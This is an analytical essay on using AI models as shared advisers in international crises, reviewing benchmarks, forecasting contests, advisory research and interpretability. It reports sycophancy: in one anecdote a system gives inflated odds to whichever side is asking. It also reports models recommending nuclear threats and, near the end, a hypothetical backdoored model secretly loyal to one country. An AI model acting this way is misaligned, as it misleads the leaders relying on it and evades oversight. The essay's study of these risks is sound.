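*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The others were about arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and whether to stop another state from building them. The researchers turned these scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences about the danger that country faced. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

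In one scenario, China has used conventional strikes to destroy half of the American nuclear arsenal. The model must advise the United States whether to hold back, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. In the example printed in the study, Gemini recommended a nuclear threat on the grounds that it would set a clear limit without starting a nuclear war.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced theirs with newer versions. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, and almost all of these recommended only a threat. Each model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never recommended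 it.

The models' willingness to recommend a nuclear option varied greatly with the country they were advising. Averaged over the eight models, 31 per cent of answers recommended one for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different forces and doctrines. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The models' explanations often referred to such policies, including China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

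This pattern would complicate the use of a shared adviser, even if each recommendation suits its country. If Washington and Pyongyang each asked a copy of the same model about the same crisis, the copy advising Pyongyang would be roughly three times as likely to suggest a nuclear option as the one advising Washington. A single system that knew it was advising both sides could take this difference into account, but separate copies would have to guess what the other had recommended.

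Copies of one model may also disagree for no good reason. When a model answered the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers matched only 43 per cent of the time, with rates from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and kept the models' usual randomness on, so a supplier could probably make the answers more consistent. Consistent answers can still be dangerous, as Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended nuclear use the most often.

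A model's advice can also vary with the language it reasons in. Jensen and colleagues used only English prompts, but they cite a 2026 study by Touchent which found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese. Two leaders who asked the same adviser the same question in different languages might therefore get different advice.

The models' leanings varied by subject. Nearly every answer advised states without nuclear weapons not to build them. But GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate with arms control agreements about 70 per cent of the time, even though Gemini often advised restraint in a crisis. Some of that resistance came from the question format. When the researchers repeated a sample of the arms control questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain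 conditions, as a human diplomat might, which the original options did not allow.

### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its multiple-choice answers but crossed the threshold for nuclear use in 64 per cent of its games. Most of this difference must come from how the tests were designed.

Part of the gap arises because a game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). This is still far below 64 per cent. The rest presumably comes from an opponent that retaliates, a score that rewards the more aggressive side, and a record of past moves that makes restraint look like weakness. The definition of nuclear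 use is also broader in the games, which widens the gap.

Neither test closely matches how a leader would use an adviser. The multiple-choice test is more like a president asking one question before a meeting, while the games are more like a president asking for advice every morning for two weeks as the other side responds. Over those two weeks, a small daily chance of terrible advice could add up, and the events of the first few days would shape the later questions. But a real president could also negotiate, wait, or ask what the other side would accept, and neither test properly allowed for that.

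Earlier studies of AI models in simulated crises are inconclusive. Jensen and colleagues summarize two from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in war games between invented countries, in rare cases as far as nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank where several of the benchmark's researchers work, ran a broader test in 2025. The test, described in *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, used 400 scenarios about crises, alliances and cooperation. All eight models recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for Russia or China. In the nuclear benchmark, by contrast, the United States received the fewest nuclear recommendations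 of any country, France received about as many as Russia, and China received slightly fewer than Britain.

The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. A country with a very strong conventional military has many ways to escalate without nuclear weapons, so a model could advise the United States to act forcefully and still rarely suggest a nuclear threat. The models also changed between the two tests. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* lists Gemini 1.5, Qwen2 and the small Llama 8B as the more escalatory models, all now obsolete. A government that measured its adviser's leanings could not assume they would stay the same after the next update.

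### Forecasting contests

Models do much better at predicting events. The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting competition open to people and machines. In September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth places among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. No AI had won before. Entrants forecast events such as changes in the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres, and the most points went to those who stayed closest to the truth for longest. One man in Texas built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

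Professional forecasters provide a stricter comparison than the people who enter the cup, who are not necessarily the world's best. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to show that the professionals were better. They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own, separate test in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of prediction.

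AI models' main advantage is the amount of work they can do. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who has worked with the AI company Preseen estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents. He also finds that these systems are sometimes too confident, misapply probability or miss connections that a person would make, though he adds that people have these faults too.

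If leaders disagree about who would win a war because the problem is complicated, as Fearon suspected, an AI system with a public record of accuracy could bring their estimates closer together in a crisis. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, whereas one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, even a poor country could afford to consult several systems instead of relying on one.

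Forecasting contests provide limited evidence of how well AI models predict war. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus Cup questions have included whether the United States would attack Iran, but the overall scores combine questions like this with others about oil, disease and business. Wars between states are so rare that it would take many years to gather enough for a separate score. Each cup also covers only about four months, while a leader deciding whether to attack needs to know what the region will look like in five years. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge in forecasting that far ahead, though AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a proper test.

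Even the best forecasters do not know what is in secret files. An excellent record on questions anyone can research shows that a system uses evidence well, but the system may still lack the evidence it would need in a crisis.

### Why a good forecaster may be a poor adviser

Forecasting contests test predictions of whether something will happen, but a president considering a strike wants to know what will happen if he orders it and what will happen if he does not. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) calls the first kind of question traditional and the second conditional. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse on conditional questions than the top superforecasters.

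Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose a neighbouring country is equally likely to be hostile or calm. Whatever the president does, the chance of war is 60 per cent if the neighbour is hostile and 10 per cent if it is calm. The president usually knows which it is, so he orders a strike 80 per cent of the time when the neighbour is hostile and 20 per cent of the time when it is calm.

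A forecaster who knows how the president behaves, but not the neighbour's mood, would correctly put the chance of war at 50 per cent if the president strikes and 20 per cent if he does not. The strike seems to add 30 percentage points to the risk, but in this example it has no effect and is only a sign that the neighbour was already hostile. The forecaster could earn an excellent score with these numbers, but a president would be wrong to treat them as advice. A dangerous strike can also look safe, if presidents tend to strike only when they are confident of getting away with it.

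To give good advice, an AI system has to estimate what a military strike would cause. Nobody can fully check that estimate, because the president can only see the result of the choice he makes. If he holds back and there is peace, he never learns whether a strike would have led to war. And if the adviser predicts an attack and its warning persuades both sides to pull back, the forecast will look wrong even though the warning was useful.

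In Alex de Waal's Iran experiment, mentioned earlier, Claude wrote a memo that gave a 35 to 45 per cent chance of a stalemate in which hardliners tightened their grip on the country. It also estimated the chances of a quick collapse and a long regional war. The memo warned that American and Israeli aims would diverge, and it recommended weighing the attack against alternatives such as sabotage and sanctions. But the probabilities in the account published by the World Peace Foundation all describe what would follow an attack. A president comparing the options would also need to know how likely each alternative was to fail.

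One war is too little evidence to judge a 40 to 50 per cent forecast. De Waal also wrote his prompt with hindsight, specifying that the attack would start with the assassination of Iran's Supreme Leader. A fair test would record forecasts for many crises before each decision, as the contests do.

### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose five governments have separate advisers that each give wrong advice 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. At least three of the five will be wrong at once only 0.86 per cent of the time. If all five governments instead share one adviser with the same error rate, all five will be wrong together 10 per cent of the time. This is the usual argument against relying on one system, and it is a good reason for a single government to seek several opinions.

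Independence is a strong assumption, however, because companies train their models on similar material. If on 6 per cent of questions all five advisers make the same mistake, and their other mistakes are independent, most of the benefit of having five disappears:

| Advisers (each wrong 10% of the time) | Majority wrong | All five wrong | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent advisers | 0.86% | 0.001% | 41% |
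| Five advisers that share some mistakes | 6.1% | 6% | 24% |
| One shared adviser | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The shared adviser does better in the last column. Five independent advisers will often include one that is wrong, and a single government that wrongly expects an easy victory may be enough to start a war. The other columns matter more when governments can restrain one another. If one of five allies has bad advice, the others may talk it out of attacking, but nobody will object if all five have the same bad advice.

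*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but it was often outvoted. Some of the vote's errors came from weak models outvoting strong ones, and exam questions often include a tempting wrong answer. An adviser on war would rarely choose from a fixed list, so the 87 per cent figure probably does not apply directly.

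*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same developer or shared a basic design, and also when they were individually more accurate. Governments would want the best models, so buying from two leading companies may provide less of a second opinion than it seems to. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a fairer measure of this overlap. The measure counts how often two models give the same wrong answer over repeated attempts, then compares this with the number expected from how often each is wrong and how often other models' wrong answers coincide. A government could use a measure like this to choose advisers that fail in different ways.

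The most dramatic forecasting figure, and also the least reliable, comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 already settled questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Spiro concludes that the three models act almost like a single oracle, and contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

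The method exaggerates the similarity. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Unsure forecasters therefore err in the same direction on the same question. If half the events happened, two forecasters who independently picked random numbers between 0.4 and 0.6 would have errors with a correlation of about 0.99. The 0.77 correlation may reflect shared blind spots, or it may reflect that the three older models were all fairly uncertain.

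All three models in the same study also overestimated how often the events they were forecasting would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Newer models may have corrected this, but a shared mistake of this kind would matter at the border, because if both leaders are told that an attack is more likely than it really is, each has more reason to strike first.

A mistake about who would win is less dangerous when both sides share it, because they can still agree on a settlement. The accuracy figures from the contests do not distinguish shared mistakes from others.

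Combining different systems can still help if someone chooses them well. The best forecasting systems often have models from several companies research parts of a question and debate the answer, according to Hindustan Times. But Wilson found that simply adding more systems made the results worse. The ten best bots finished almost level with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question. A shared adviser could also use several models internally, which would protect it from the faults of any one model but not from mistakes they all make. Two leaders who received the same wrong answer might each take the other's agreement as confirmation.

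## How leaders and officials respond to advice

Advice can prevent a war only if it changes what a leader does. Very few heads of government are known to have consulted AI during a crisis, so the best evidence from real decisions about war concerns human advisers.

### Hawks and doves in the White House

Political scientists collected the records of 2,685 meetings between 1947 and 1988 at which American presidents, from Harry Truman to Ronald Reagan, discussed foreign policy with their advisers. About 29 per cent were formal meetings of the National Security Council. The researchers wanted to know whether hawkish advisers, who tend to think force is effective and appropriate, push presidents towards conflict, or whether presidents would have made the same decisions without them.

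To find out, they had to estimate how hawkish each of the 1,134 people in these meetings was, without relying on what those people argued there. They used Cold War surveys in which members of the foreign policy elite answered 15 questions on subjects such as using force to contain communism. They trained a statistical model to predict those answers from a person's background, including party, decade of birth, education, and military or diplomatic service. Then they applied the model to the biographies of everyone who had spoken in the meetings.

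Research assistants also recorded every substantive decision that a president approved. The researchers classed 702 of the 950 decisions about adversaries as conflictual, a category that runs from threats to the use of force, and the other 248 as cooperative.

In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of presidents' contributions asked others for information, ideas or recommendations. In another sample, advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely than those at the 20th to recommend coercion or conflict. Presidents also seem to have acted on the advice they heard. With advisers weighted by how much they spoke, the expected number of conflictual decisions was more than three times as high with the most hawkish group as with the most dovish. A president's own hawkishness had no consistent effect, although eight presidents are too few to settle the matter.

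Hawkishness varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them, and the result held when the researchers compared meetings under the same president. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects presidents who already wanted a confrontation choosing hawkish advisers. A test that did not use the meetings also found that the United States got into more military disputes in months when the NSC's senior members were more hawkish. However, this is not an experiment, since nobody assigned advisers at random. The tripling also compares two extremes, so an ordinary change of staff would matter much less.

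If human advisers' leanings matter this much, an AI adviser's probably would too. Advisers influence presidents by supplying facts, describing the kind of problem they face and recommending what to do, and an AI system can do all three. The description of the problem may be the hardest influence to notice. An adviser who described the Korean conflict of 1950 as communist aggression instead of a civil war had made the case for intervention before recommending anything.

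In simulated crises, some models have escalated more readily than others, so governments that shared an adviser would all get advice with the same hawkish or dovish leaning. A dovish adviser might calm both sides of the border dispute, but if only the prime minister listened to it, she might concede more than she needed to.

The researchers expect advisers to matter less under dictators who punish disagreement and leaders who are closed to advice. An AI adviser might help where disagreement is punished, but probably not where the leader won't listen. Steve Witkoff, for example, already had access to plenty of good advice when he began negotiating with Russia and Ukraine for President Trump. He declined to consult any experts on either country beforehand, according to The Bulwark's *Trump Is Doing Structural Damage to American Intelligence*.

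### Trusting a machine too much or too little

People may rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias, or reject it even when it is more reliable than the alternative, which is called algorithm aversion. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured both among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

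Each person had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, each with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, the person gave an answer, received a recommendation described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing. The table covers the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against a picture guide.

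| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

So the cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the AI. One possible reason is that they were better at the task, since people who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice. But the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the source had been thoroughly tested, while whether it was a machine or a person made little difference. If leaders behaved the same way, their willingness to follow a shared adviser would depend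 more on whether they believed it had been thoroughly tested than on whether it was human.

Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it is much more common than automation bias. This probably overstates the difference. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, close to the number expected if they included every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions ≈ 524), so they seem to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as averse to algorithms. The researchers acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it.

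Rejecting correct advice can be disastrous. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the researchers, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

The cadets' results can show that automation bias is stronger in some people than in others, and perhaps that training reduces it, but they are a poor guide to how presidents would behave. The cadets were volunteers in their early twenties with a few bonus marks at stake, and the right answer was visible on the screen. A president deciding on a strike has days or weeks, a large staff and a political career to protect, but cannot look up the right answer. The experiment also did not test a common form of automation bias, in which people fail to act because a machine has not raised an alarm. The researchers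 surveyed the public in 2022 but the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI.

There is little evidence from more senior people. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which technology and regional experts worked through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When the organisers offered them an AI assistant that suggested military options, the experts wanted to know how it worked, why it made its recommendations, and how its suggestions compared with those of the people around the table. They treated its advice as one more opinion to check before trusting it, and this checking could slow decisions down. The workshop was a discussion, not a controlled experiment, but it is more consistent with the cadets' behaviour than with the fear that officials will obey any machine.

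Chivvis and Kavanagh also report an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. A leader who blamed a border incident on bad advice from an AI system might therefore get little sympathy. A rival who used the same system might be more forgiving, having seen its mistakes first-hand, but nobody appears to have tested this.

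### When nobody knows the advice came from AI

Unlike the cadets, commanders may not know when they are dealing with an algorithm. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn its conclusion into a standard report, which officers treated as ordinary intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which summarises CNN's reporting, aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials took a closer look and stopped the operation.

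The analyst trusted the chatbot too much, while the commanders trusted a military report without knowing that a chatbot had supplied its central claim. A head of government who never used a chatbot could also act on a chatbot's conclusions without knowing it. Training in scepticism about AI would not have helped the commanders unless somebody had labelled the report as containing AI output. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed forces had no common guidelines for catching them.

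A better system would make fewer of these mistakes, but people might check it less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If a shared adviser had been right for ten years, leaders might be less likely to notice a mistake and more likely to act on it.

Leaders can also come to trust a system after very little evidence. Grok reportedly predicted that celebrations would follow the capture of Venezuela's president, and they did. Trump came away thinking that Grok was "ingenious", according to anonymous TIME sources quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026). But predicting that many people will celebrate the fall of a deeply unpopular ruler does not take much insight, and a correct prediction there is little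 evidence that the same chatbot could predict how a nuclear power would respond to a blockade.

### Telling leaders what they want to hear

Goldhaber listed sycophancy as one of the dangers. It can arise from training, because developers often adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. Flattery from a machine is easier to mistake for a neutral assessment than flattery from human advisers, because a president usually knows that the advisers want something.

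In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how leaders make decisions in crises, warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases and make their own assumptions look like objective analysis. If the president in the border dispute asks how a limited strike would restore deterrence, the question already assumes that it would. A system that answers the question as asked might produce ten pages of competent detail without mentioning that the strike could start a war.

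Even a more careful answer can mislead if it is too neat. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an essay that uses the search for Osama bin Laden as an example. On 1 May 2011 President Barack Obama's advisers had seen much the same intelligence about a compound in Pakistan, but they disagreed about how likely it was that bin Laden was there. The essay imagines an AI system merging their views into a probability of 63.7 per cent. Obama would have had a more precise number but less idea of why his advisers disagreed. Probabilities are still worth using, because they can be very accurate, but a leader also needs to see the range of views and the reasons for them.

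A model's estimates may also favour whichever side appears to be asking. In *The AI Lawyer Trap*, Sanford (2025) describes asking an AI system about an invented lawsuit between two companies. The system gave Company A a 65 per cent chance of winning when he posed as its head, but only 25 per cent when he posed as the head of Company B. This is one executive's anecdote about a system from 2025, and some of the gap may have been random. But an adviser that did the same in the border dispute would give the two leaders incompatible estimates and leave no deal that both would accept. They might be worse off than with separate national advisers if each thought that the other had heard the same figure and was bluffing. The supplier could test for this fairly easily by asking the same question from both sides and comparing the answers, and rival governments ought to make such a test one of their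 first conditions.

Even with a good model, leaders can end up with advice that only confirms their views if they consult it only after they have made up their minds. Before he became president of South Korea, Lee Jae Myung said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. He later used Gemini to rebut critics. A leader who uses AI this way is looking for support and can keep rephrasing the question until the AI provides it.

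### Whether a machine would dare to disagree

The best argument for a machine adviser is that it has no career to lose. Cyprus Mail's *Three reinforcing forces why nobody stopped the Iran war* (2026) describes the final White House meeting, on 26 February 2026, before the United States joined the attack on Iran. General Daniel Caine, the country's most senior military officer, listed the risks, including the difficulty of securing the Strait of Hormuz, but gave no opinion. Colleagues said he privately thought the war was a terrible idea. Vice-President JD Vance told Trump that it was a bad idea but that he would support it. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, was worried about another war in the Middle East but did not think it was her place to say so.

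The column gives several reasons for their restraint. They had seen Trump dismiss people who resisted him in his first term. They had also seen his gambles succeed, so they may have wondered whether he knew something they did not. And each could assume that somebody better placed would speak up. An AI adviser would not worry about being sacked, and if Trump had asked it directly whether to attack, it could not have left the answer to a colleague.

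It is less clear that this would have changed the decision. Trump had already heard the main risks from Caine, and Claude warned of much the same dangers in the memo it later wrote for Alex de Waal using only sources available that day. Nobody with authority at the meeting would flatly tell the president not to do it. A machine can type those words, but they are easy to ignore because it risks nothing by typing them. When a general threatens to resign over a war, the president learns how strongly the general believes it is a mistake, and has to consider what the public will think.

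A company that wants to keep a government contract also has a reason to make its model more agreeable, because a leader who dislikes one model's answers can switch to another. Trump's order to stop using Claude came after a dispute over how the government could use the model, not over unwelcome advice, but other suppliers will have noticed the order.

An AI adviser would also depend on the people who write the reports it reads. In Homeland Security News Wire's *What They Want to Hear*, a former CIA official who briefed the vice-president says that intelligence staff have been learning to keep quiet because of firings and revoked security clearances since 2025. If analysts leave an unwelcome finding out of a report, the AI's advice will not reflect it, even if the AI has no fear of punishment.

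Some people who have advised presidents doubt that today's models would dissent. Jason Furman, who led President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, said he would now use AI instead of hiring 20 economists, though he later allowed for a skeleton staff. A former member of the council's staff replies in Mint's *AI advising the White House?* that the council's most important job is to stop bad ideas, and that AI models tend not to call them out. The economist Kenneth Arrow often said the most valuable thing he had ever done was to write a memo opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with an atomic bomb, when he was on the council's staff in the 1960s. In the Mint writer's experience, dissent came mostly from staff on loan from universities and other agencies, who had less to lose than political appointees. By that logic, an AI should be very good at dissenting if its developers want it to,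 because it has no career to protect.

The adviser could be trained or instructed to challenge leaders. The essay that HeadTopics summarises calls for a "benevolent antagonist", which would look for the strongest competing explanation and separate facts from predictions. A shared adviser might have an advantage here, because a president can order his own government's system to be more supportive but could not change a system whose rules several governments had to approve. Still, a leader who has reached the top by ignoring doubters, and who has real enemies trying to undermine him, may mistake criticism for sabotage, especially if it comes from a system that his rival helped to design.

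### Groupthink

Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to settle on one view and stop examining the alternatives. Chivvis and Kavanagh think AI could reduce it by proposing options nobody had mentioned and criticizing the one everybody preferred. They also think AI could make groupthink worse if officials came to see the system as all-knowing. One of their experts compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and a junior analyst might hesitate to contradict either one.

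Consulting more agencies would not necessarily help. If the CIA, the State Department and the armed forces all analyse a crisis with the same few AI models, they may make the same mistakes, just as national advisers might, and the president may take their agreement as confirmation. The essay in HeadTopics calls this "synthetic consensus".

Having officials write down their own estimates before they see the machine's could help, because the president can then tell whether they reached the same view independently. The cadets worked in this order, giving their own answers before they received any advice, and they rarely followed the AI into a mistake. The experiment did not test giving the advice first, so it is unclear how much the order helped, but governments could adopt the practice at almost no cost.

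### AI as a go-between

An AI system can also work with people on both sides of an argument. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published tests of the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on divisive political questions. The system drafted several statements for each group, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the broadest predicted support. It then revised that statement in response to the members' criticisms. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, the human mediators were not professionals, and the participants were strangers discussing public policy, with nothing to lose by compromising.

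In a later project, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders held online discussions between April and July 2024, and language models helped to find and draft points of agreement. The discussions produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84 per cent of the participants on each side supported. This level of agreement is impressive so soon after the attacks of October 2023, but peacebuilders are unusually willing to agree with the other side, and no government or armed group took part.

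Neither project tested the hardest part of mediation between states, where leaders have reason to hide what they would accept. The method looks more useful once two leaders have agreed on terms and must persuade their own people. A system good at finding wording both sides can accept might save some deals that the public would otherwise reject.

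## Whether the adviser would have to be interpretable

The claim that a shared adviser would have to be interpretable can be a prediction that leaders would not rely on a black box when deciding whether to go to war, or a rule that they should not, even if they would like to.

The prediction already looks doubtful where leaders trust the supplier. Trump questioned Grok about Venezuela though he couldn't see how it reached its answers. The West Point cadets cared more about whether a source had been thoroughly tested than about whether it was human. But neither Trump nor the cadets had much reason to think that an enemy had tampered with the system. A prime minister who shares an adviser with a neighboring country's president has far more reason to suspect tampering, and so to want to inspect how the adviser works.

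### What a leader or a rival could check

"Transparency" can mean at least four things. A model can be simple enough to read, such as a points system in which mobilisation adds three points to the risk of war and a hotline between the capitals subtracts one. A large language model can write an explanation of its advice. Researchers can read the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. And the owner can disclose how the model was trained, what standing instructions it receives, and who pays for it.

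| | What a leader could check | What a rival state could check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model simple enough to read | Every step from the facts to the advice | The same steps, with pencil and paper | The facts, or the points each fact earns |
| An explanation the model writes | Whether the argument holds up and its sources exist | The same, if the leader shares it | The explanation may not be the real reason for the advice |
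| A reading of internal activity | Whether the model considered something it left out | Signs of a hidden loyalty, if the owner gives access to the weights | The parts of the model that nobody understands |
| Openness about training and owners | Who had a chance to influence the advice | Whether the owner followed an agreed procedure | Habits the model picked up by accident, or false records |

Suppose the adviser urges the prime minister to pull her troops back from a ridge because, it says, they are too far from their supplies. Her generals can measure the distance, but they cannot tell from the explanation whether the model would have urged withdrawal anyway because somebody had trained it to favour the opposing president. Examining the model's internal activity might reveal that, and training records might show who could have done it.

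### The case for requiring it

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against black boxes in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She criticised the common practice of keeping the black box, building a simpler model that imitates its answers, and presenting the simpler model as the explanation. The imitation cannot match the original in every case, or nobody would need the original. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which. Even when they agree, they may have reached the answer in different ways.

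Rudin also denied that accuracy requires a black box. Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A short list of rules did about as well as COMPAS on data from Florida. The list predicted an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can read that list in a few seconds, and a defendant can dispute it.

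This half of her argument is hard to apply to war. Her examples mostly start from tables of data whose columns already have a clear meaning, whereas an adviser in a crisis would have to work from cables, satellite pictures and speeches. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can interpret an ambiguous note from a foreign ministry. Kaplan points out that anyone could see how early rule-based AI systems worked, but that researchers struggled for decades to write down even what a five-year-old knows. Leaders who followed Rudin strictly would probably have to do without a general AI adviser and keep a few simple tools for narrow questions. Her criticism of explanations still applies to any adviser that leaders did use.

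Another argument for interpretability is that leaders have a duty to give reasons for using force. Under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, a state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council immediately. The American War Powers Resolution requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to tell Congress why, and on what authority, within 48 hours. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, argues that an opaque adviser makes such duties harder to enforce. Government lawyers can ask an official which considerations mattered, but they have trouble finding out which factors shaped an algorithm's output, or whether its makers collected the training data lawfully. Influence also shifts from lawyers to engineers, who decide which outcomes the system should favour. Many of the officials who might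 supervise those engineers admitted to a congressional commission's staff that they did not understand basic AI concepts.

The duty falls on the president, though, not the adviser. A president who has independent grounds for using force can state them without knowing how the model works, just as he need not know how a spy satellite works. The duty rules out only the answer that the system recommended it. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, worry that leaders will come close to giving that answer, because they will mistake a model's output for a reasoned and even ethical judgement and then hand over responsibility for the decision. Part of their case is that language models only predict the next symbol and cannot reason, which is hard to reconcile with what the best models can now do. But the worry about responsibility doesn't depend on that claim, since leaders might be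 even more tempted to hand over responsibility to a model that reasoned superbly.

For rival states, the most important argument for interpretability is that the adviser could be secretly loyal to one country. Somebody might train a model to behave normally almost all the time and favour that country only under certain conditions. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find this. If one question in a million triggers the behaviour, 10,000 random test questions have about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. A competent saboteur would choose a trigger that appears only in a real war, such as a particular pattern of troop movements. Looking inside the model might be the only way to find the hidden loyalty beforehand.

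### The case for trusting a black box

Requiring an AI adviser to be interpretable looks like a double standard, because human advisers are opaque too. A president cannot inspect a general's brain, and the general may be wrong about why he favours an attack. Leaders manage by considering an adviser's record and interests and by seeking a second opinion.

Human advisers are easier for a leader to judge than a machine is. A president knows a good deal about what his generals are likely to want and fear because he is a person himself, and he can sack them. When a Russian envoy told Milošević to take NATO seriously, Milošević did not need to see into the envoy's mind, because he knew whose side Russia was on. Two leaders sharing an AI adviser could not infer its motives from a known allegiance, so they would need other evidence of them.

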